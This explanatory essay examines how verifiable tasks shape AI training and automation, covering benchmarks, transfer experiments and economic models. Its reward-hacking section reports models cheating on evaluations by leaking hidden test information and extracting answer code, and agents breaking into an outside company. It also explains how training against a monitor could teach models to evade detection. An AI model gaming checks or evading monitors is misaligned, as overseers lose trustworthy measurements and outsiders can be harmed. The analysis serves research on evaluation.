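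At the index's launch, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new results in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from larger budgets, which rose from $30 per project at launch to between $50 and $150, and from adding a second agent that criticized each piece of work so that the first could revise it. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best agent today would probably score higher.

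In the early results, evaluators found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and faulty files in 17.6%. A program could catch many of the incomplete or faulty submissions by checking that every file exists, opens and has the right length, but it would have much more trouble detecting amateurish work, such as a childish-looking logo.

Some faults are hard even for a person to find. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

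Epoch AI has tested more recent models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, holding them to the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models in its title and four others, and none of the six met the employee standard.

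A client may need every requirement met, so a score of 65% on a rubric doesn't mean that 65% of the work is finished. In the benchmark based on users' real coding sessions, GPT-6 Astra met about 70% of the criteria but completed only about a quarter of the tasks. With between eight and nine criteria per task, it would have completed only about 5% of the tasks if its failures had been spread at random, so the failures were evidently concentrated in some of them. Two models with the same average score could therefore complete very different shares of the tasks.

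### Reward hacking

An omission can let bad work through even if the model did the task as instructed. In reward hacking, the model exploits the check instead. People usually call this cheating when it happens in an evaluation rather than in training. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. This definition depends on what the model does, so nobody has to establish whether it intended to deceive.

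Measured rates of cheating vary a great deal. In the automated alignment experiments, models cheated in about 2% of attempts. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR adds that the instructions and wording of a task can affect the rate.

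The cheating made it almost impossible to measure what the model could do. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
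| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (three of seven) if those attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above 50%, so the way cheating is counted could determine whether tasks of this length fall within the model's time horizon.

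Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and the most sensible of the three for deciding whether to rely on the model's work. But it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

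Cheating can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, AI agents in an evaluation broke into an outside company, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The same problem may also occur in ordinary use. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement. Reward hacking during training could cause such behaviour, but so could poor instructions or a misunderstanding of the request.

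### How selection magnifies a check's errors

Whatever causes a check's errors, they matter more when good work is rare. Suppose a check passes 95% of good work and 5% of bad work, and a model makes 1,000 attempts:

| Good attempts | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Share of passing work that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

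The check is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row it passes about five times as much bad work as good. If a company tried such a check on easy tasks and found that 95% of the passing work was good, it would be badly wrong to expect the same on much harder tasks.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the last row, requiring work to pass two such checks raises the share of passing work that is good from 16% to 78%. But two AI judges may miss the same faults. If the second check passes half of the bad work that got through the first, the share rises only to 27%.

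Reward hacking makes this worse by raising the share of bad work that passes. If training doubled that share from 5% to 10%, the figure in the middle row would drop from 68% to 51%.

In a real example from the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected both sets of files, and tuned it so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier AI systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people accepted at most 35% of the projects that the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% of the projects, and people accepted at most 44% of those.

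The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did. It could therefore be useful for comparing models, but a client who used it to decide which work to pay for would mostly pay for bad work. The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging these projects requires opening the files in professional software and using it competently, which current agents do poorly. For example, a judge that can't use the 3D software won't notice that the bathroom picture is fake.

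### When good work adds little

Code that is correct, clear and honestly produced still has to become part of a product people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, so each release involved up to 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

Some of that extra activity may be valuable, since a release can contain more features or fewer bugs than before. But according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the study, downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because a better version can help existing users without attracting new ones. The figures show that coding activity is a poor proxy for value, but they don't measure how much value the extra code added.

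He et al. found pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is only a proposed change, so the increase doesn't measure how many useful changes the projects gained. Suppose a project used to receive 100 proposals a month and merge 70. With 209 proposals, it would have to merge more than a third of them to exceed 70. It would also have 109 more to read each month, so human checking could limit how much gets done.

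Counting finished projects can also misrepresent their value. The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $144,000 in total, but half of them cost $200 or less. A model that completed only the cheaper half would earn at most a sixth of the money. Scale AI therefore also reports the dollar value of the projects each agent completes.

Failed attempts also cost money. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of projects. If every attempt had used the full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in attempts, compared with an average of $633 for human work. The actual cost was lower because many projects didn't reach the limit, and a client could save more by giving the model only the kinds of work it does well. But someone would still have to check which attempts had succeeded.

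Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, *GDPval* and APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole digital professions. For example, the bathroom project came with a brief, site photos and measurements, while a working architect may have to help the client decide what to build and then deal with changes of mind. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients or have results that take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

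AI's benchmark scores seem to have grown faster than its economic effects. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason, besides researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade, is that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. A high score may then partly reflect practice on that kind of question.

### Whether better checks solve these problems

Designers can repair a check once they know how it fails. The maintainers' rejections, for instance, show which criteria the tests lacked. A program can enforce formatting rules, and an AI judge could look for verbose code or missing documentation. In 2025, METR already saw agents making decent but incomplete progress on these qualities. It suggested that the gap would be less likely to last if AI judges could provide a useful reward for those qualities.

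OpenAI said in July 2026 that flaws in evaluations had recently become easier to detect. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, reports that rubrics updated during training, by comparing the model's own outputs, did better than fixed rubrics written by people and reduced reward hacking among high-scoring answers. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this result because it promotes its own training environments.

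This reply is convincing for many omissions, because once someone notices a missing criterion, the developer can apply it to every later attempt. But each repair requires comparing the check with something better, and that comparison can go out of date, as it did for the Remote Labor Index's AI judge when newer models arrived. Developers would therefore need to keep paying people to review samples of work from each new model.

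Repairing a check is less dependable against reward hacking, because training can reinforce whatever cheating the repaired check still misses. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a monitor detects 80 of them. If training penalizes those 80, the kinds of cheating the monitor detects should become rarer. The other 20 still earn the full reward, so training makes the kinds of cheating it misses more likely. The measured rate of cheating could fall to zero while the true rate stayed at 2% or rose.

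METR has a similar concern about future models. It is somewhat reassured that people could detect GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easily, since this suggests they would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR approves of OpenAI's precaution of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide cheating there.

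A better check on the code won't help if the product adds little value. The accountant could test whether the reminders work by sending them to a random half of the late payers and comparing how much each group pays. This would take weeks for each version of the program, and it wouldn't show whether settling the disputed bills would have brought in more.

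## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks transfers to other work

If a model could apply skills learned on checkable tasks to other work, developers wouldn't need a check for every kind of work. In April 2025, Toner wrote that AI progress over the next couple of years would depend largely on which areas beyond mathematics and coding allow a computer to grade answers to hard problems automatically, and on how much improvement in areas with automatic grading carries over to other tasks.

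Rubrics, resolved forecasts and simulated offices extend automatic grading to new areas. Training on tasks that can be graded automatically may also improve a model's work on tasks that can't, an effect called transfer. Suppose training on code raises a model's success rate by 20 percentage points on code and by 16 on legal advice. It would then hardly matter that legal advice lacks a good check, and sorting jobs by how checkable they are would predict little about where models improve. If legal advice gained only 2 points, the sorting would matter a great deal.

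### What could carry over

Toner notes that reasoning models sometimes detect a mistake, go back and try again, and that they seem to have learned this from training heavy in mathematics and code. They also break problems into smaller pieces. Both habits would help with the bakery's memo. A model could treat the breach, the damages and the deadline as separate questions, then revise its advice if it found the deadline had passed. Persistence with tools may carry over too, since a model that has learned to read an error message and try another command can do the same when a spreadsheet won't open.

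Taste, tacit knowledge and a sense of audience seem less likely to transfer. A model can pass every software test and still be unable to judge whether a reader wants one page or ten. Even the ability to notice mistakes may not transfer, because a model that fixes its code when a test fails may not recognize that a paragraph is dull and needs rewriting.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

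Hu and colleagues compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects covered by that training and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Results varied widely between models, and eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on. One coding model gained 30 points in code but lost 23 elsewhere.

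Those models differed in many ways besides subject, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 on the other subjects combined, improving at code and getting worse at the knowledge questions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They conclude that gains carry over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning and can disappear where the patterns differ.

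Transfer also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B rose from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning test but fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of tool use. Gemma-3-12B fell from 69.3% to 65.0% on planning but rose from 43.3% to 52.6% on tool use.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which training changes how often a model chooses each strategy. With two strategies and one training problem, it comes down to

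new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^similarity.

Suppose a model uses algebra half the time on a mathematics problem, and training raises this to 90%, so the odds of using algebra rise from 1 to 9. On a new task with a similarity of 0.5, where the model also used algebra half the time, the odds rise from 1 to 9^0.5 = 3, or 75% of the time. This helps if algebra works on the new task, but if only the other strategy works, the model's chance of choosing it has dropped from 50% to 25%.

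A model may also fail to use what it has learned. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model trained on puzzles about strings of symbols learned to derive answers on familiar kinds of puzzle. On unfamiliar kinds, it went back to trying possibilities one by one, which didn't work well. Adding a related kind of puzzle to the training restored the better strategy.

The review *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes the strong transfer from mathematics, code and science to how often these subjects appear in pretraining text. Reinforcement learning would then mostly bring out skills the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, work that people rarely write about would presumably benefit least.

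### Measuring transfer

A simple measure of how far skill carries over is

transfer ratio = gain on unchecked tasks ÷ gain on checked tasks.

A ratio of 1 means that unchecked tasks improved as much as checked ones, and a negative ratio means that they got worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published a similar measure, which divides each gain by the model's starting score before averaging. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, and its average relative gain on four mathematics tests was 176%. They also gave it four tests that need little reasoning:

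| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 1% |
| HaluEval (recognizing invented content) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 14% |

The average gain is 52%, so the ratio is 52 ÷ 176, or about 0.29. Nearly all of that gain comes from CoQA, and without that test the ratio is 0.05. If gains are measured in percentage points instead of relative terms, the ratio is 0.29 with CoQA and 0.15 without it.

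Very low starting scores can make transfer look larger than it is. Huan and colleagues report a ratio of about 0.8 for other kinds of reasoning, mostly because of a planning test on which the untrained model scored 10.7%. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same untrained model on a test of the same name. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently, so some of the apparent transfer may just be the model learning to give its answers in the expected form. After mathematics training, instruction-following scores rose slightly for Huan and colleagues' model but fell from 66.2% to 59.6% for Cheng and colleagues' model.

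All these tests, including the ones in law and medicine, have answer keys. They measure transfer between subjects, which is only loosely related to transfer from checked to unchecked work.

### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each, using either an answer check or a reward model trained on human preferences. An AI judge then compared the copies' replies with a reference model's on two conversation benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

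| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics with answer check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points and the MATH500 score by only 8.2, a transfer ratio of about 3. This is misleading, because the starting model was a base model and bad at answering users at all, so it had far more room to improve at conversation. A better comparison is with the gain from training on chat directly:

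(29.9 − 4.3) ÷ (61.2 − 4.3) = 0.45.

On AlpacaEval, mathematics training achieved 45% of the gain from direct training, and on Arena-Hard it achieved 71%. In the other direction, chat training achieved 93% of the gain from mathematics training on the MATH500 benchmark, although the reward model had no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognize correct reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that training on knowledge questions also improved mathematics, so skill may transfer more easily to mathematics than from it.

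More checkable practice didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, was trained with an answer check on questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as the 5,000 mathematics problems used to train the other model. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. If checkable practice improved conversation slowly but steadily, General-Reasoner should have scored much higher than the other model.

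With a second AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training also scored higher than mathematics training on AlpacaEval, but by a smaller margin (21.9 to 8.9). The models tested were small and gave single replies, and people might judge those replies differently. The results provide little evidence about work such as writing a legal memo or managing a project for a month.

### Why frontier models can't settle the question

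The most capable models have improved at work that is hard to check. Their scores on *GDPval* have risen, and Mantic forecast well with models it hadn't trained to forecast. Transfer from mathematics and code could explain both results.

They could equally be due to direct training, which outsiders can't rule out because the leading developers don't publish what they trained on. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research using reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade such tasks automatically at scale, or had needed only a little training on browsing because the underlying model had already learned so much from mathematics and code.

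When developers describe their training, it often combines automatic checks with learned rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an openly released model, describes rule-based checks for code, logic and instruction-following, and a reward model that compares other replies with a fixed reference. If that model became better at giving advice, either kind of reward could be the cause. Researchers are also working on direct rewards for writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a reward that identifies expert writing, because models trained without a good check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

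*R2-Write* (2026) compares models with their reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning improved scores on two creative writing benchmarks, but by much less than in mathematics, which suggests that long deliberation helps less with creative writing. The comparison doesn't measure transfer from training, because a model may still use what it learned in mathematics when its reasoning is off.

### What a clean experiment would need

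A clean experiment would start from a model that already follows instructions and answers in the right format, so that learning the format wouldn't be mistaken for transfer. Researchers would train one copy only on checkable tasks and another directly on the unchecked work, using equal computing, and publish all the training data. Experts would then judge work from both copies and the original model without knowing which had produced it. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several starting models, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same problems.

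Measuring transfer is expensive because experts have to grade the work. Suppose training on checkable tasks raises a model's accuracy on them by 20 points, and experts then grade 400 pieces of other work from the original model and 400 from the trained copy. If they accept 40% of the original's work and 50% of the copy's, the transfer ratio is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, but sampling error in the experts' results alone gives a 95% range of about 0.16 to 0.84. Grading 4,000 pieces from each would narrow the range to about 0.39 to 0.61, but at an hour per piece, it would take one expert about four years of full-time work.

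### Who expects what

Dario Amodei expects broad transfer. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalize well, but GPT-2 learned from a wide range of internet text and did. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics competitions and has since spread to code and many other tasks, so he expects it to generalize too. He said there was already substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, but he cited no measurements, and his company sells the models. He expressed a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

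Patel is more sceptical. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points to the many companies building environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do whatever people can is not imminent. In the interview, he asked why anyone would build an environment to teach a model to use Slack if it could pick that up by itself. Some sceptics argue that most jobs can't be practised in simulation at all, because success depends on real customers whose preferences nobody knows in advance.

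Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalize, not to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't cover every possible sentence. Patel's dilemma also omits a middle case, in which models can learn on the job but learn faster with preparation. Companies train new employees for the same reason. Heavy spending on environments is therefore compatible with both views.

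Toner's own guess in 2025 was in between. She expected automatic grading to reach some new areas, but only a small proportion of what people want AI to do. She thought transfer from those areas would let developers get excellent results elsewhere with small, hand-picked sets of examples. She didn't know whether one set could cover something as broad as being a personal assistant, or whether booking flights and scheduling meetings would each need their own.

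Yin and colleagues' results support part of this, since 5,000 chat prompts were enough for a large improvement. But the model trained on mathematics before chat scored only slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained only on chat (80.3 versus 79.4), and much lower on AlpacaEval. The experiment showed no clear sign that training on checkable tasks made the later chat training more effective.

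AI companies could test Amodei's and Patel's views more directly with environments they already have. They could train a model on 20 office programs, then measure how much it improved on five it had never used. If Amodei is right, the improvement on those five should grow as the training covers more programs, even if none of the training programs is much like them.

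## What verifiability predicts about the order of automation

Transfer between tasks seems to be partial, at least in small models. So among digital tasks with similar training data and pay, models should improve sooner at those that are easier to check, and employers should automate those tasks sooner. This prediction would fail if, over two or three years, models improved just as fast at tasks that are hard to check. Researchers would have to score how easy each task is to check in advance. Otherwise, they could decide afterwards that whatever AI had learned must have been easy to check.

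The rapid progress in software fits the prediction, but software has other advantages too. Separating their effects from that of cheap checks requires tasks where the explanations point in different directions:

| Rival explanation | Useful comparison | Where models improve faster if checks matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of text and code to learn from | A rare programming language with good tests, and legal advice | The rare language |
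| Developers know the field | Payroll calculations, and choosing research projects | Payroll |
| Customers pay for it | Competition mathematics, and management consulting | Competition mathematics |
| The work is already digital | Bug fixes, and software architecture | Bug fixes |

Competition mathematics was among the first subjects where reasoning models excelled, although hardly anyone pays for the answers. This suggests that revenue alone does not explain which tasks are automated first, though AI companies also gain prestige from such results and may expect the skill to carry over to paid work.

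A better test would follow one kind of task before and after it gains a check. Suppose models' scores in two similar fields of mathematics both rise by 5 points in a year. One field then gets a library of formal definitions, and the next year its scores rise by 15 points while the other field's rise by 7. The annual gain grew by 10 points in the first field and 2 in the other, so the new check would account for about 8 points. But developers tend to build checks where they already expect progress, so the most informative cases are those where someone built the check for another reason.

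The prediction covers both training and an employer's decision to accept the work, and the two can need different checks. For example, a person can judge a generated picture at a glance even if no program can.

### When verification costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the employer's side of this. A firm can profitably automate a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to have people verify the result when this costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay to avoid errors. More computing power and data lower the cost to automate. The cost to verify is

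verifier's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ verifier's experience.

The delay before an outcome is known ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. The formula includes the whole delay, not just the hours of review, because the person who approves an investment remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experienced people can anticipate outcomes, which lowers the cost of verification, but they charge more. If a verifier with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

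The two costs divide work into four regimes:

| Regime | Can AI do it cheaply? | Can people verify it affordably? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A mathematical proof that a program can check |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A corporate strategy that takes years to succeed or fail |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Mentoring a troubled teenager |

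The first two examples are based on Catalini and colleagues' discussion, while the pipe and the teenager are added illustrations.

The Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can do work that people can't easily check, complicates the prediction that easily checked tasks will be automated first. A model can learn to write plausible strategy papers by imitating existing ones, or by training on whether readers find them convincing. Firms might therefore automate this work early even though nobody can tell whether the advice is good.

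Firms may use AI without verifying its work because they don't pay for all the harm its errors cause. Suppose a person writes a report for $1,000 without serious errors. AI writes it for $10, but 2% of its reports contain an error that causes $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $2,000 per report. Having an expert verify each report costs $1,500. If the firm bears all the harm, it should keep the human writer, because AI costs $2,010 per report without verification and $1,510 with it. If the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, unverified AI costs it $210 and is the cheapest choice. Unverified AI remains cheaper than the human writer until the firm bears about half of the harm.

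Catalini and colleagues argue that strict liability or compulsory insurance would make firms spend more on verification. They also explain why the market may not correct the problem by itself. Buyers often can't tell verified work from unverified work, so cheaper unverified work can drive out verified work. Firms also have less incentive to invest in better ways of checking because their competitors would benefit too.

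Verification could also become more expensive. Junior staff learn to judge work partly by doing it, so a firm that automates junior jobs may later run short of experienced verifiers. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing some of this experience with simulated practice.

The model's main simplification is that it represents the difficulty of verification mostly as delay. For example, it would treat a board's decision to reject a merger as slow to verify, even though waiting would never reveal what would have happened if the merger had gone through.

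### A fast core and a slow periphery

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, focus on how AI gets the data to learn each task. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work. More data make machines more productive at the task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A machine's productivity at a task is

task-specific factor × (useful data)^η,

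where η is between 0 and 1, so each additional piece of data helps less. In their simulations η is 0.2. Doubling the data then raises productivity by about 15%, and doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data.

In the model, verifiability acts through the task-specific factor. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that easier-to-verify tasks may accumulate data faster per unit of work. This is only one possible reason the factor differs between tasks, and the model includes no estimate of the effect's size.

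Data from one task can also help with another, as when practice at coding improves reasoning in general. Farboodi and colleagues consider an economy with a core of tasks, such as software, where data from one task readily helps with the others, and a periphery that benefits little from that data. The core automates first, partly because little useful data reaches the periphery and partly because computing power is worth more in the core. If an hour of computing saves $10 in programming and only $6 in handling insurance claims, a firm with limited computing will use it for programming. Stronger data-sharing within the core can therefore delay automation in the periphery, even though no peripheral task has become harder.

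When the model leads to full automation with a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to

time^(−η/(1−η)).

With η at 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so the time elapsed must grow 16-fold for labour's share to halve. If people still did 10% of tasks in year 10 of this phase, they would do 5% in year 160. With η at 0.5, they would reach 5% in year 20. The length of the tail depends heavily on η, which nobody has measured for the whole economy. The early phase can be much faster. In one simulation, machines take over about 95% of tasks before progress slows markedly.

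Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. If the economy can keep adding capital, such as data centres and robots, a simplified version of the model instead reaches full automation in finite time, along with explosive growth. The model therefore gives a reason to expect delay in automating the last tasks only while computing power is scarce.

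Another weakness is that the model treats the volume of work as a source of useful data. A thousand recorded negotiations would let an AI imitate negotiators, but wouldn't show which of them could have got a better deal. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies currently hire experts to label data for some tasks, and think this may be an early, temporary problem.

Both models work out what would follow from certain assumptions. Neither tests whether firms have actually automated verifiable tasks first.

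### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Jobs combine tasks, and one task that AI can't do may keep a person employed. The essay on Alex Imas's Substack compares this to a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs whose overall quality is the product of the quality of each task. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks and achieves a quality of 0.8 on each, where 1 is perfect. The overall quality is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A machine then takes over three of the tasks, with a quality of 0.9 each. The worker spends all eight hours on the fourth and raises its quality to 0.95, so the overall quality rises to 0.9³ × 0.95, or 0.69.

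If the machine could do the fourth task only at a quality of 0.6, replacing the worker would lower the result from 0.69 to 0.44. The worker now does only one of the four tasks but is more valuable at it than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that indices that average exposure across separate tasks overstate displacement.

This doesn't guarantee that the same number of people keep their jobs. If the worker needed only two hours for the fourth task, one person could do it for four times as many projects, and the firm might hire fewer people unless demand grew. Jobs also depend on whether the remaining task is necessary, since a client may accept a slightly worse report without it if the report costs much less.

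Firms can also automate a step that AI does relatively badly because of the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies work made up of consecutive steps. Suppose AI does the first and third steps, and the second costs $8 with AI or $5 with a person. If each handover costs $2, passing the work to the person and back raises the human cost to $9, so the firm leaves all three steps to AI. Demirer and colleagues report that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A step's position in a workflow is therefore another possible explanation for the order of automation, and a hard-to-check step may be automated early because its neighbours are easy to automate.

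### What the data show so far

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models' time horizons on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics competitions and science questions, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

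Computer-use benchmarks generally have automatic checks too, so this lag needs another explanation. The paper introducing one such benchmark, OSWorld, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, but driving differs from the other tasks in many ways besides how it is checked. METR also warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore includes hardly any tasks that are expensive to check.

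Among more recent benchmarks, the best score on SWE-bench Pro, which uses software tests, rose by 57 percentage points in eight months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges, rose by 13 points in about nine months. The difference is much smaller when measured by the odds of success, which rose about 13-fold on SWE-bench Pro and about 7-fold on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks also differ in difficulty and content, many SWE-bench Pro tests are faulty, and the Remote Labor Index agents got larger budgets over time. These results are consistent with the prediction but provide little support for it.

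METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude. It also cautions that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, rather than what an employee who knows the company well could do.

Labour-market data measure automation more directly. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, as cited by Catalini and colleagues. An August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put this age group's employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

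Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. The 2025 study found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where they mainly use it to assist with work. This pattern supports the view that AI contributed to the declines. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes could have reduced openings for young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

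Even if AI caused the whole decline, that wouldn't show that verifiability mattered. The study sorts occupations by exposure, which for digital work is only loosely related to how easily a model could be trained to do it. Researchers could test for an effect of verifiability by comparing equally exposed occupations whose tasks have high and low verification scores. They would also need to separate entry-level work from senior work, because junior staff may get the tasks that are easiest to check.

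Records of current use have a similar limit. *Working with AI* (2025) matches conversations with a chatbot to the work activities in O\*NET. A language model identifies whether the chatbot is performing an activity and estimates how much of that activity, across all occupations, the chatbot could do with the ability shown in the conversation. This measures where AI seems applicable, but not whether the user had a good way to check the answer. People may also use a chatbot just because it writes well, even for work that is hard to check.

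None of these data isolate the effect of verifiability. The benchmark comparisons mostly leave out work that is hard to check, and the employment and usage data don't measure how easy the work is to check.

### The argument for short timelines

People who expect AI to do most valuable work within a few years sometimes base this on verifiability. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training works where checks are cheap.
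2. Enough valuable work, above all AI research, has cheap checks or can be given them.
3. Transfer or AI judges will cover the rest.

The claim with the most evidence is that training works where checks are cheap. The strongest objection is that a model can improve its score without becoming equally useful. For example, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed their tests. A cheap check also doesn't help if the model never succeeds, as with factoring very large numbers. Defenders can reply that developers keep improving both the checks and the models' starting ability, and that computer use was only about two years behind despite its poor start. This is a good reply for tasks where people can identify what the check missed, but a weaker one where errors stay hidden for years.

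The claim about AI research matters most because faster research could shorten every later step. Critics can apply the O-ring argument to research too, because judgement that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. Defenders answer that even a 2.5-fold speed-up would be large, since five years of progress would take two. Experiments on small models may also replace some of the judgement, but only if methods that work on those models also work on large ones.

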